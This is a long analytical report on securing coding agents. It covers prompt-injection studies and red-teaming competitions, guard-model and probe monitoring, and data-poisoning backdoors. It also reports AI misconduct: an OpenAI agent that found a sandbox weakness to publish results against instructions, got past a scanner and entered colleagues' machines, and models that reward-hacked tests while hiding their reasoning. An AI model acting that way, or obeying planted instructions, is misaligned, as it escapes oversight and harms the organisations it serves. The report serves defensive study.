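This risk doesn't depend on where the model runs. A company with its own model server still downloads packages, receives customers' tickets and opens suppliers' documents, and hostile text can come in with any of them. Nakibly and Babo found an example in a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Its users could request features, the bot filed the requests as GitHub issues, and the owner had a coding agent implement them. One user who requested a new command also asked the agent to make it award that user a million points whenever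 someone used it, and to keep this secret during review. A company whose support system turns customers' emails into tickets for an agent has the same weakness, even if all its servers are on its own premises.

### How often agents meet such text

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. They also checked the README files of the two million most popular repositories and found attacks in four of them. Both researchers work for the security company Radware, which has little commercial reason to understate the danger.

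At that rate, agents that read a million random items a year would meet about 0.3 attacks, but attackers don't choose targets at random. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories of six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine named tools or output fields specific to the target's agent, so the attackers had evidently studied its set-up. The count excludes instructions in plain view and malicious code inside packages, so it is a lower limit for public GitHub, and it is of little use for estimating the risk in private ticket systems.

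The most common aim, in 19 of the 43 attacks, was to steal secrets such as access tokens. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed HTML comments from the text, no model carried out any. An organisation can easily add that filter, but it only stops attacks hidden in HTML comments.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

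In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI's announcement gives the ratio but not how often either group followed such instructions.

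Results like this also depend on how hard the testers try. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute raised the attack success rate from 11%, for the best existing attack, to 81% by writing new attacks for that model. Repeating attacks also helped, raising the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model is old, but a low success rate for published attacks may still only mean that the developer has seen them.

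CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways in 2026. Its private benchmark, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For the first test, CAISI collected 31 public attacks and used them to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks, placing the hostile text in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, task and placement, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured how often that attack succeeded on another set. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test.

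In the second test, an automated system tried one attack after another, tailoring them to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones. The US models had their providers' safeguards switched on, which may account for some of their lead. This test was more realistic than the first, but it covered only one malicious task and one attack route, with five runs per model, and neither test involved programming.

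### A competition with 272,000 attempts

CAISI also helped analyse a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its final message. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which is reassuring because several of the models' developers sponsored the competition and have staff among the paper's authors.

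Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), both closed models. The success rate was lower in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in scenarios with other tools. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers rarely know that much. But persistent attackers can still succeed when the rate per attempt is low. Opus 4.5 eventually failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

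Afterwards the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. They worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL and 35% on Kimi K2. Success rates on closed models again varied a lot, from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus.

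An attacker who guesses which open-weight model a company runs can also download it and test attacks on it in private, as often as they like. To test them on a closed model, the attacker has to send them to the provider, which may notice.

### Do closed models resist better?

CAISI's results favour US closed models, but two academic comparisons from 2026 show no clear divide between open and closed models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness in simulated versions of widely used services. Their 1,998 indirect attacks, in which a third party plants the instructions, covered 14 fields, including coding.

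| Model | Weights | Harness | Success of all indirect attacks | Success in coding | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | OpenAI Agents SDK | 28.5% | 15.7% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | OpenClaw | 41.7% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | OpenClaw | 17.7% | 7.9% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | OpenClaw | 35.6% | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.7% | 79.3% | 93.6% |
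| GPT-5.4 | Closed | OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.0% | 62.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Claude Code | 25.2% | 56.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Google ADK | 55.7% | 77.9% | 100% |

gpt-oss-120b looks safer than most of the closed models, partly because it is less capable, and that is not a reliable defence. It failed half of the ordinary coding tasks, and Chen and colleagues report that it complied with most attacks but was often too weak to finish them. Attacks also succeeded more often, 32.8% of the time, on tasks in a computer's file system. DeepSeek V4 Pro's resistance is harder to attribute to weakness, because it completed nearly every coding task and still resisted most of the coding attacks.

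The researchers developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, mainly in OpenAI's harness, and kept those that worked. This probably makes the closely related GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 look worse, and it may make DeepSeek look better. The two rows for GPT-5.2 are a fairer comparison because only the harness differs. Between them, the overall rate fell from 46.7% to 35.6%.

The other comparison, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gave 19 models a command line and 40 tasks such as debugging and deploying software. The open-weight models ran on the researchers' own server, and the closed ones were reached through APIs. The average attack success rate was about 20% for the seven open-weight models and 21% for eleven closed ones. The closed average leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6 because a cost limit cut its runs short. The open-weight models had at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't represent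 a large model such as GLM-5.2 well. Several of the closed models were also old or small.

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time in that study, a high rate even though it was one of the most capable models. The model often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. Because it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, a developer who checked only whether the work was done would usually have missed the attack.

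The tests suggest that the best closed models resist hijacking better than the open-weight models in the same tests, especially when attackers tailor their attacks, but some closed models do no better than open ones. None of these comparisons includes GLM-5.3 or any GPT-6 model, so an organisation choosing between current models has to run its own tests.

### When running the tests is enough

Some attacks on coding agents work without changing the model's behaviour. If an attacker has changed a repository's test files, an agent that runs the tests also runs the attacker's code, just as a human developer would.

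In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on the task. They placed malicious scripts in copies of 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 in them 1,920 times. An attack succeeded if a secret reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

| What the user asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
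| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

An agent running the tests may execute the poisoned file without inspecting it, whereas one fixing a bug reads and edits selected files. Running the tests was also the riskiest task in smaller trials with GPT-5.5, with a different harness, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues then gave the agent security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. It warned users more often, but the thefts didn't clearly decrease, partly because many warnings came after the script had run.

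All the models in that study were closed. Switching to a stronger model seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the agent is doing what its user asked.

### Calculating the harm

An attack on a coding agent has to pass three points. The agent must read the hostile text, the model must follow it, and nothing outside the model may stop the resulting action. So, roughly:

expected successful attacks = hostile texts read × attack success rate × chance that nothing outside the model stops the action

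For theft, the last factor is the chance that the agent has permission to read the code and can also get it out. Suppose an attacker is targeting a company whose agents read 20 texts a year containing instructions to steal source code. Assume that a frontier model follows these instructions 2% of the time and an open-weight model 20%. Assume also that an agent with open internet access can send the code out in 90% of cases. For an agent with no route to the internet, the figure should be zero, but assume 1% to allow for mistakes, such as a forgotten proxy server.

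| Set-up | Calculation | Expected thefts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, open internet access | 20 × 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Open-weight model, no internet route | 20 × 0.20 × 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Frontier model, access to the provider only | 20 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, the weaker model would lead to one-ninth as many expected thefts as the stronger model with open access. It remains safer as long as fewer than 9% of its attempted thefts succeed (0.02 × 0.90 ÷ 0.20). Even if every hostile text led it to attempt a theft, the expected number of thefts would be 0.2 a year, compared with 0.36 for the stronger model.

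The last row matters just as much, because customers of a frontier API can restrict their agents too. They still have to allow connections to the provider's address, and a hijacked agent might use that access to upload files to the attacker's own account with the provider, hence the assumed 5%. The advantage comes from blocking the network, which private inference makes easier but doesn't do by itself.

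*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) measures a related problem, in which coding agents cheat on benchmarks by looking up the published solution. With a network connection, DeepSeek V4 Flash tried this in 30.2% of cases and succeeded in 28.4%. Without one, it still tried in 25.4% of cases but never succeeded.

### What a blocked network doesn't prevent

The five types of harm in *INFUSE* are stealing data, corrupting data, gaining extra privileges, disabling protections and tampering with the software supply chain. Only data theft, by definition, requires a way to send data out of the network. An agent can do much of the rest on a closed network. It might delete a database, rewrite a repository's history, create an administrator account or put a malicious package on the company's internal server.

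Sabotaged code is the hardest to contain, because the agent's code is supposed to leave the isolated workspace. *Twin Agent* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that fix bugs, gives the example of a malicious issue that makes the agent add a backdoor. Once a colleague approves the change and the company deploys it, the backdoor runs on servers that may well have internet access.

The same calculation gives a different answer if the agents also read 20 texts a year that ask for a backdoor, with the same success rates, and reviewers miss 30% of the backdoors. The frontier model then lets through 20 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.12 backdoors a year, and the open-weight model 20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 1.2. If the two kinds of attack are equally common, the isolated open-weight model is better than a frontier model with open access only if a theft costs the company more than about 3.4 times as much as a backdoor.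 That may be true for a company whose whole value is in its secret code, but a company that makes software for hospitals might judge otherwise.

All these inputs are invented. A real company should use a separate success rate for each kind of attack, because in CAISI's early experiment it was much easier to get the agent to do some malicious tasks than others. It was easy to make the agent run a malicious script, which was also very damaging.

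### Controls that don't rely on the model

Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a set of attacks that had worked especially well. Adding explicit warnings about planted instructions to the prompt cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two guard models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, only brought it down to about 44%, perhaps because their developers had designed them for harmful chat messages. The warnings are easy to add and worth including, but they made one model noticeably worse at its ordinary work and still let through about one attack in seven. Dziemian and colleagues, who found attack templates that worked across many scenarios and several model families, call for limits built into the system around the model.

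Narrow permissions limit the harm hostile text can do through an agent. An agent that looks for duplicate bug reports only needs to read reports and add a label. If Google's agent had no shell and no access to the token, the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI report could not have done what its author wanted, even if the model had followed it. Passwords and keys in a developer's environment can also be kept from agents that don't need them. An agent that does need a credential can get one that works for a single repository and expires when the task ends.

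**Isolated workspaces.** The agent can work in a disposable container or virtual machine that holds a copy of one repository and has no connection to live databases. If it deletes everything, the company can discard the workspace and start again. The agent's work should leave the workspace only as a proposed change. The build server also needs isolation because it will run any test the agent has altered, often with access to more secrets than the agent had. *AgentBouncer* (2026) proposes finer control by checking an agent's system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or network connections.

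The safest rule for outbound traffic is to block every address except the few that the work requires, such as an internal server of vetted packages. The agent should be able to download from that server but not upload to it. The rule should also cover name lookups, since an attacker can hide data in them. It should be enforced by the network rather than the harness, whose sandbox may not cover every tool. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, such a block would have stopped every theft they counted, although the malicious scripts would still have run.

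A person should confirm actions that are hard to undo, such as merging code, deleting data, installing a new package or changing permissions. The list has to be short, or people will start clicking "yes" without reading. The approver needs to see the actual command or code change, because a hijacked agent's summary may leave out the important part. One attack from the competition forged the model's reasoning to make it start a second coding agent with permission checks off, and labelled the command low-risk, so an approval system that relied on the label would have let it through.

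Approvals also need to be recorded where outsiders can't write. Nakibly and Babo found many projects whose agents coordinate through hidden notes in GitHub threads. Across ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment in those threads can forge such a note.

It also helps to separate reading from acting. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports can run without permission to change code and pass a short description to another agent that has that permission. *Twin Agent* divides the work similarly, with an "Explore Agent" that gives compact hints to a "Safe Agent". A hint can still carry a bad suggestion, but a short one gives an attacker less text to work with and is easier to check.

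These limits also help against hidden behaviour in a model's weights, and against attacks that monitoring would reveal only afterwards. They make the agent somewhat less convenient to use, so a company may want to vary them by task. An agent that edits the company's own well-reviewed code might keep a few extra tools. One that builds a stranger's repository and runs its tests should have no secrets, no outbound connection and a workspace that the company deletes when the task ends.

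## What monitoring is lost, and what can an organisation build itself?

Restricting what an agent can do prevents some harm, but somebody still has to notice when a person misuses the model or an agent goes beyond its task. With a frontier API, the provider does part of this monitoring. An organisation that runs its own model has to do all of it, although it can see some things that an API customer can't.

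### What a provider watches for

A provider checks single requests and looks for patterns across sessions and accounts. It also has investigators who follow up suspicious activity, suspend accounts and use what they learn about one attacker to recognise the next. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped to find the accounts, and Anthropic used the analysis to update its classifiers.

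Some misuse looks harmless in any one request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company stopped, describes a network of dating apps that presented Claude to users as real people and charged for messages. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the apps in two weeks. The apps' instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange. OpenAI also cites attackers who coordinate across accounts and agents that continue after their user tells them to stop. Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or Private Safety Processing still have monitoring across requests, and they hold the records themselves.

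A provider also sees attacks on many organisations. In another case from Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated test system, which then revealed the company's API keys. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, changing the method slightly for each. Each company could see only what happened on its own systems, but Anthropic could connect the attacks because the criminal was using its model.

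A single organisation can run classifiers, compare requests over several weeks and suspend a login, but it can't see what the same attacker did elsewhere. The developer of its open-weight model can't supply that information either. Tse and colleagues write that once weights are public, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Providers do publish some of what they learn. Anthropic's report lists internet addresses and domains that attackers used, and any company can block them or search its network logs for them. But the report came out in September 2026 and covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so some of this information was probably months old.

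Provider monitoring can also be slow when an attacker uses a real customer's key. Anthropic reports that one criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and that a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can't count the ones it missed, so the report doesn't show what share of attacks a provider catches. Private inference prevents anyone who can't reach the internal network from using a stolen key to the model server, though an intruder already inside the network could still use one.

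### What the operator can see

An operator can log everything that passes through its server and link it to the organisation's other records. A useful log entry records the developer and device, the task, the exact model version, each tool call with its output, and the changes to the repository. If an agent opens a credentials file at three in the morning, the security team can check whether the developer logged in from the usual laptop and whether any machine made an unusual network connection soon afterwards. An API provider would see the request but not the organisation's login or network records.

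Storing every request in full would waste a lot of space, because a harness such as Codex resends the whole conversation with each request. If a task takes 200 requests and the conversation grows steadily, the average request is half as long as the last one, so the stored text is about 100 times as long as the final conversation. The operator can avoid this by storing only the new text in each request.

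*AgentGuard* (2026) shows what an organisation can do with detailed logs. It derives rules from some of 642 recorded failures of coding agents. Each record includes the task, the agent's steps, the tools' output and the effects on the repository. The agent loads the rules relevant to its task before using a tool. The paper sets aside 100 of the 382 tasks to test the rules on failures that weren't used to derive them, a precaution worth copying. Test designers provoked the failures by adding a bad step to each task, so a company's own log would better show what goes wrong in its repositories.

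An API customer can also build most of this by sending its traffic through its own gateway. Zero data retention limits only what the provider stores, so the customer can still keep its own records. But the customer usually can't get the model's full written reasoning or its activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text).

**Written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Providers of closed models often withhold this text because competitors could train on it. Anthropic's API, for example, returns a coded reference to Claude's raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. An open-weight model writes its reasoning as ordinary text on the operator's server, so the operator can log all of it and have another model check it.

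In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95% of the main kinds of cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught about 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Organisations that download a model usually don't know whether its developer trained it in a similar way, so innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence of good behaviour.

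In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, R1 mentioned it in its reasoning 39% of the time and Claude 25%. Both models are old, and a model can use a hint in a quiz without writing much down. A long attack on a company's systems would take more planning, so more of it might appear in the model's reasoning. But an operator of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can't assume that either model writes down everything that influences it, and should test this before relying on the reasoning to monitor it.

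### How guard models work and how well they do

Most guard models are themselves language models. They take a prompt, a response or both, along with a list of forbidden categories, and produce a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can often use the probability of the "unsafe" label as a score and set a threshold for alerts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

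Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard come with predefined categories. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the paper had to supply one to test the model. Published results for gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform under a company's own policy.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent test. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated guards and general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guard models. The table shows some of the systems that were best at detecting harm in each task.

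| Task | System | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, asked plainly | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests, asked plainly | gpt-oss-120b, used as a guard | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Planted instructions | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Planted instructions | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |

The 0.0% false-positive rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the test contained only 300 harmless requests. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Waibl and colleagues also deliberately left out borderline requests.

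Guard models can wrongly flag many harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions with alarming wording. Two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 72.7% and 82.2% of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. *Exstill* uses these figures to promote its own guards, which flagged 7.2% and 14.9%, so they need independent confirmation. But BELLS-O found a similar weakness in specialised jailbreak detectors. The typical detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models.

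This matters for a software company because engineers routinely use words like "kill", "inject" and "exploit", and a security team's prompts would look even more suspicious. An organisation can measure the problem by running a guard on a week of its own harmless traffic before letting the guard block anything.

Running the guard is cheap. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B cost about 13 cents per thousand prompts, or $13 a day for 100,000 requests. It cost much less when the server batched prompts. Each prompt took 0.19 seconds, so checking all 200 requests in a task before the model answers would add about 38 seconds. An agent's prompts can be far longer than those in the test, which would increase both the cost and the delay.

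An organisation that uses a language model to write its test prompts should avoid testing a guard from the same model family. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with 97%, partly because another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After the researchers had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other guards' scores hardly changed.

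### Judging what an agent does

BELLS-O didn't test guards on agents, whose actions are harder to judge. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review a database change, and the agent applies the change to the live database. Engineers use that command every day, and it is unsafe here only because the developer only asked for a review.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested three open guards on records of complete agent runs from six benchmarks. It scored them by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect guard. If half the runs were unsafe, a guard that labelled everything safe would score about 33.

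| Method | Average score | Average score on unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG, a guard designed for agents | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Simple probe on internal activations | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Refined probe | 86.2 | 65.7 |

For the last column, Jiao and Anderson trained each probe on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. The guards received no such training, and their scores differ slightly between columns because the test runs differ.

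To find out why the guards did badly, Jiao and Anderson built pairs of runs with identical messages and actions. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, which made the action unsafe in one run and safe in the other. The guards' verdicts were no better than chance on these pairs, yet a simple classifier could detect a difference in the models' activations.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The probes in this study did much better than the guards on familiar kinds of runs, but the simple probe had almost no advantage on an unfamiliar benchmark. A company would therefore need labelled examples of its own agents' mistakes. Jiao and Anderson trained on about 5,700 runs, and few companies will have that many at first.

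Access to activations is also less of an advantage for private operators than it seems, because the study's probes read the activations of small separate models that processed a transcript of the agent's run. An API customer with complete transcripts could do the same. Probes on the agent's own model might detect things that never appear in its text, but the study didn't test that. Software for serving models quickly may also need changes before it can save activations. Providers can read the activations of their closed models too, and Anthropic says it extended its probes after analysing the 832 banned accounts.

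A general-purpose model may be a better judge of actions than a small guard, but it still misses many unsafe ones. In *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a desktop computer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with suitable instructions caught 48% of unsafe actions, while DeAction, a purpose-built guard, caught 21%. When they labelled an action unsafe, they were usually right (77% and 82% of the time, respectively), so most of their errors were unsafe actions they missed.

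*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models mostly look for forbidden actions and may overlook an agent's failure to do something required. For example, an agent with permission to delete old records might do so without first making the backup that company rules require. None of its actions is forbidden, so the guard has nothing to flag. A simple program that checks for a recent backup would be more reliable than a guard model in this case.

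### How OpenAI monitored its own agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when its staff used a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to a public GitHub repository. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its benchmark method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it.

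No attacker was involved, and the harm was the one feared by companies that keep their code secret. OpenAI notes that earlier models stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them, so a more capable agent may need closer monitoring than a weaker one.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model found a way past it. Both its reasoning and its comments to the user stated that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough, because each step could look acceptable alone.

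OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far. If it detects that the agent may be bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions than before, and that all the missed ones were low severity.

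That judgement is debatable. In one missed case, the agent logged in to its user's other machines and tried to enter colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. A company whose agents can reach live systems might consider both serious.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That result applies only to this deployment, since in the same month OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face.

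Asking the developer to review a paused session takes little effort, and other organisations can do the same. The developer knows what the task was, and each person has only a few alerts to handle. But this review works only when the agent is at fault. If an intruder is using the developer's login, the intruder will approve the alert, so suspected misuse by a person has to go to the security team.

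### One harmful request in 100,000

False alarms usually decide whether a monitoring system is usable. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a company's agents send 100,000 requests a day and one of them is harmful. That is less traffic than it sounds, because 500 tasks with 200 requests each would produce it. A classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it produces:

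true alerts = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500

About one alert in 557 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 42 hours a day. That requires seven people reviewing for six hours each, or about ten employees once weekends are covered. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one are also likely to start dismissing alerts without reading them.

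A second check can shorten the queue of alerts. Suppose a larger model re-examines each flagged request along with the rest of the task, and keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 5% of the false ones. Alternatively, the company could alert its staff only when a flagged request also comes from a device that isn't registered to the developer. Assume half of harmful requests come from such devices, but only one in a thousand harmless requests do.

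| Method | False alarms per day | Harmful requests caught per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 500 | 0.90 | 42 hours |
| Classifier, then a larger model | 25 | 0.81 | 2.2 hours |
| Classifier and an unregistered device | 0.5 | 0.45 | 5 minutes |

With the larger model, one person can handle the queue in a morning, but the system misses 19% of harmful requests instead of 10%. With the device check, almost half of the alerts are real, but it misses more than half of the harmful requests, including everything a malicious employee does on a registered laptop. A company could send the device alerts to whoever is on call at night and leave the rest of the larger model's queue until morning.

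These calculations assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If alarming words mislead both models, the larger one might keep half of the false alarms, leaving 250. The 0.5% false-alarm rate may also be too low. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 requests resembled the hard OR-Bench prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard and the versions of Qwen3Guard in that test would each flag at least 727 of them.

One harmful request a day is also far too high an estimate for most companies with vetted staff. At one a month, the classifier alone would produce about 15,000 false alarms a month and an average of 0.9 true alerts.

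Whether the classifier judges single requests or whole runs matters as much as its accuracy. If the 0.5% false-alarm rate applies separately to each request, a harmless task with 200 requests has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. Pausing the agent at every flag would interrupt most tasks. A classifier that judged each of the 500 tasks once, with the same error rate, would raise only two or three false alarms a day. However, Jiao and Anderson found that current guard models are poor at judging whole runs.

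Some alerts need no language model. If an agent's workspace should have no internet access, any attempt to connect to an outside address is worth investigating, and so is any use of a fake password that the company has left in a repository as bait. Some alerts may have harmless causes, such as a build script that checks for updates, but the company can usually remove these one by one. Such rules are probably the best place for a small security team to start.

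The team also has to decide in advance who may pause an agent or suspend a colleague's login, and who does so at night. A company too small to do this itself might hire an outside firm to watch its alerts. That firm should receive only the category and time of each alert, because sending it the prompts would reveal the code to another company.

### The log is a new secret

A complete log collects source code, error messages, customers' data from test files, and any passwords an agent has printed in one place. This material would otherwise be spread over many repositories and laptops, so an intruder who copies the log doesn't have to search the rest of the network for it.

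Anthropic's threat report gives an idea of what such records contain. In it, Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Some requests sent through Moonshot AI contained internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies, and some sent through DeepSeek contained credentials for a Russian government database. The people who typed these requests apparently did not know that a third company would see them. Anthropic competes with both developers, and its account is an accusation, not a court finding.

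An operator can reduce the danger by removing recognisable passwords and keys from a request before logging it. It can keep the full text for a few weeks, and only the times, logins and alert categories for longer. The log needs its own encryption keys and a short list of people who may open it. Like Anthropic, the operator can record each time somebody opens it in a second log that those people can't edit. Agents should have no access to either log, and neither should the model server's administrators if the organisation is large enough to separate the jobs.

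A company that deletes prompts after a week can't reconstruct an intrusion it discovers after a month. But keeping them for years means a breach would expose more data, and a court may order the company to produce them. Longer retention makes more sense for agents that can change live systems than for an assistant that only answers questions.

Employees also have rights over what their employer records. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had told him beforehand that it might monitor his messages, and how extensively. EU data-protection law requires employers to have a specific purpose for such records and to keep them only as long as that purpose needs them. In Germany, a company with a works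 council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. US law gives employers more freedom, though some states, including New York, require them to notify staff of electronic monitoring.

Developers tell coding assistants things they might not put in an email. A log may show that a developer doesn't understand a basic part of the job, or has asked for help with a job application or a medical letter. If managers can use the log to rank their staff, developers may turn to personal accounts on outside services, which would send the code where the company didn't want it to go. The company can lower this risk by telling staff what it records, restricting the log to security investigations, and requiring a second person, perhaps from the works council, to approve any search for a named employee.

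## What must an organisation trust when it downloads a model?

Logs and guard models can catch bad behaviour once a model is running, but an organisation that downloads a model must also decide how far to trust the files. A developer collects training data, trains the weights and publishes them. Someone else may quantise or fine-tune those weights and publish the result. The organisation picks one of these versions, loads it into an inference server (the program that runs the model and answers requests) and may fine-tune it further. Casper and colleagues note that these chains often cross borders, and that their complexity makes it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who was responsible.

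### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. An attacker can create one by putting poisoned documents on web pages that developers are likely to collect as training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although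 the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, a bigger data set gives no protection. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded.

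The study doesn't show that any published model contains a backdoor, or that 250 documents could make a model write vulnerable code. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a backdoor produce vulnerable code than gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are far bigger.

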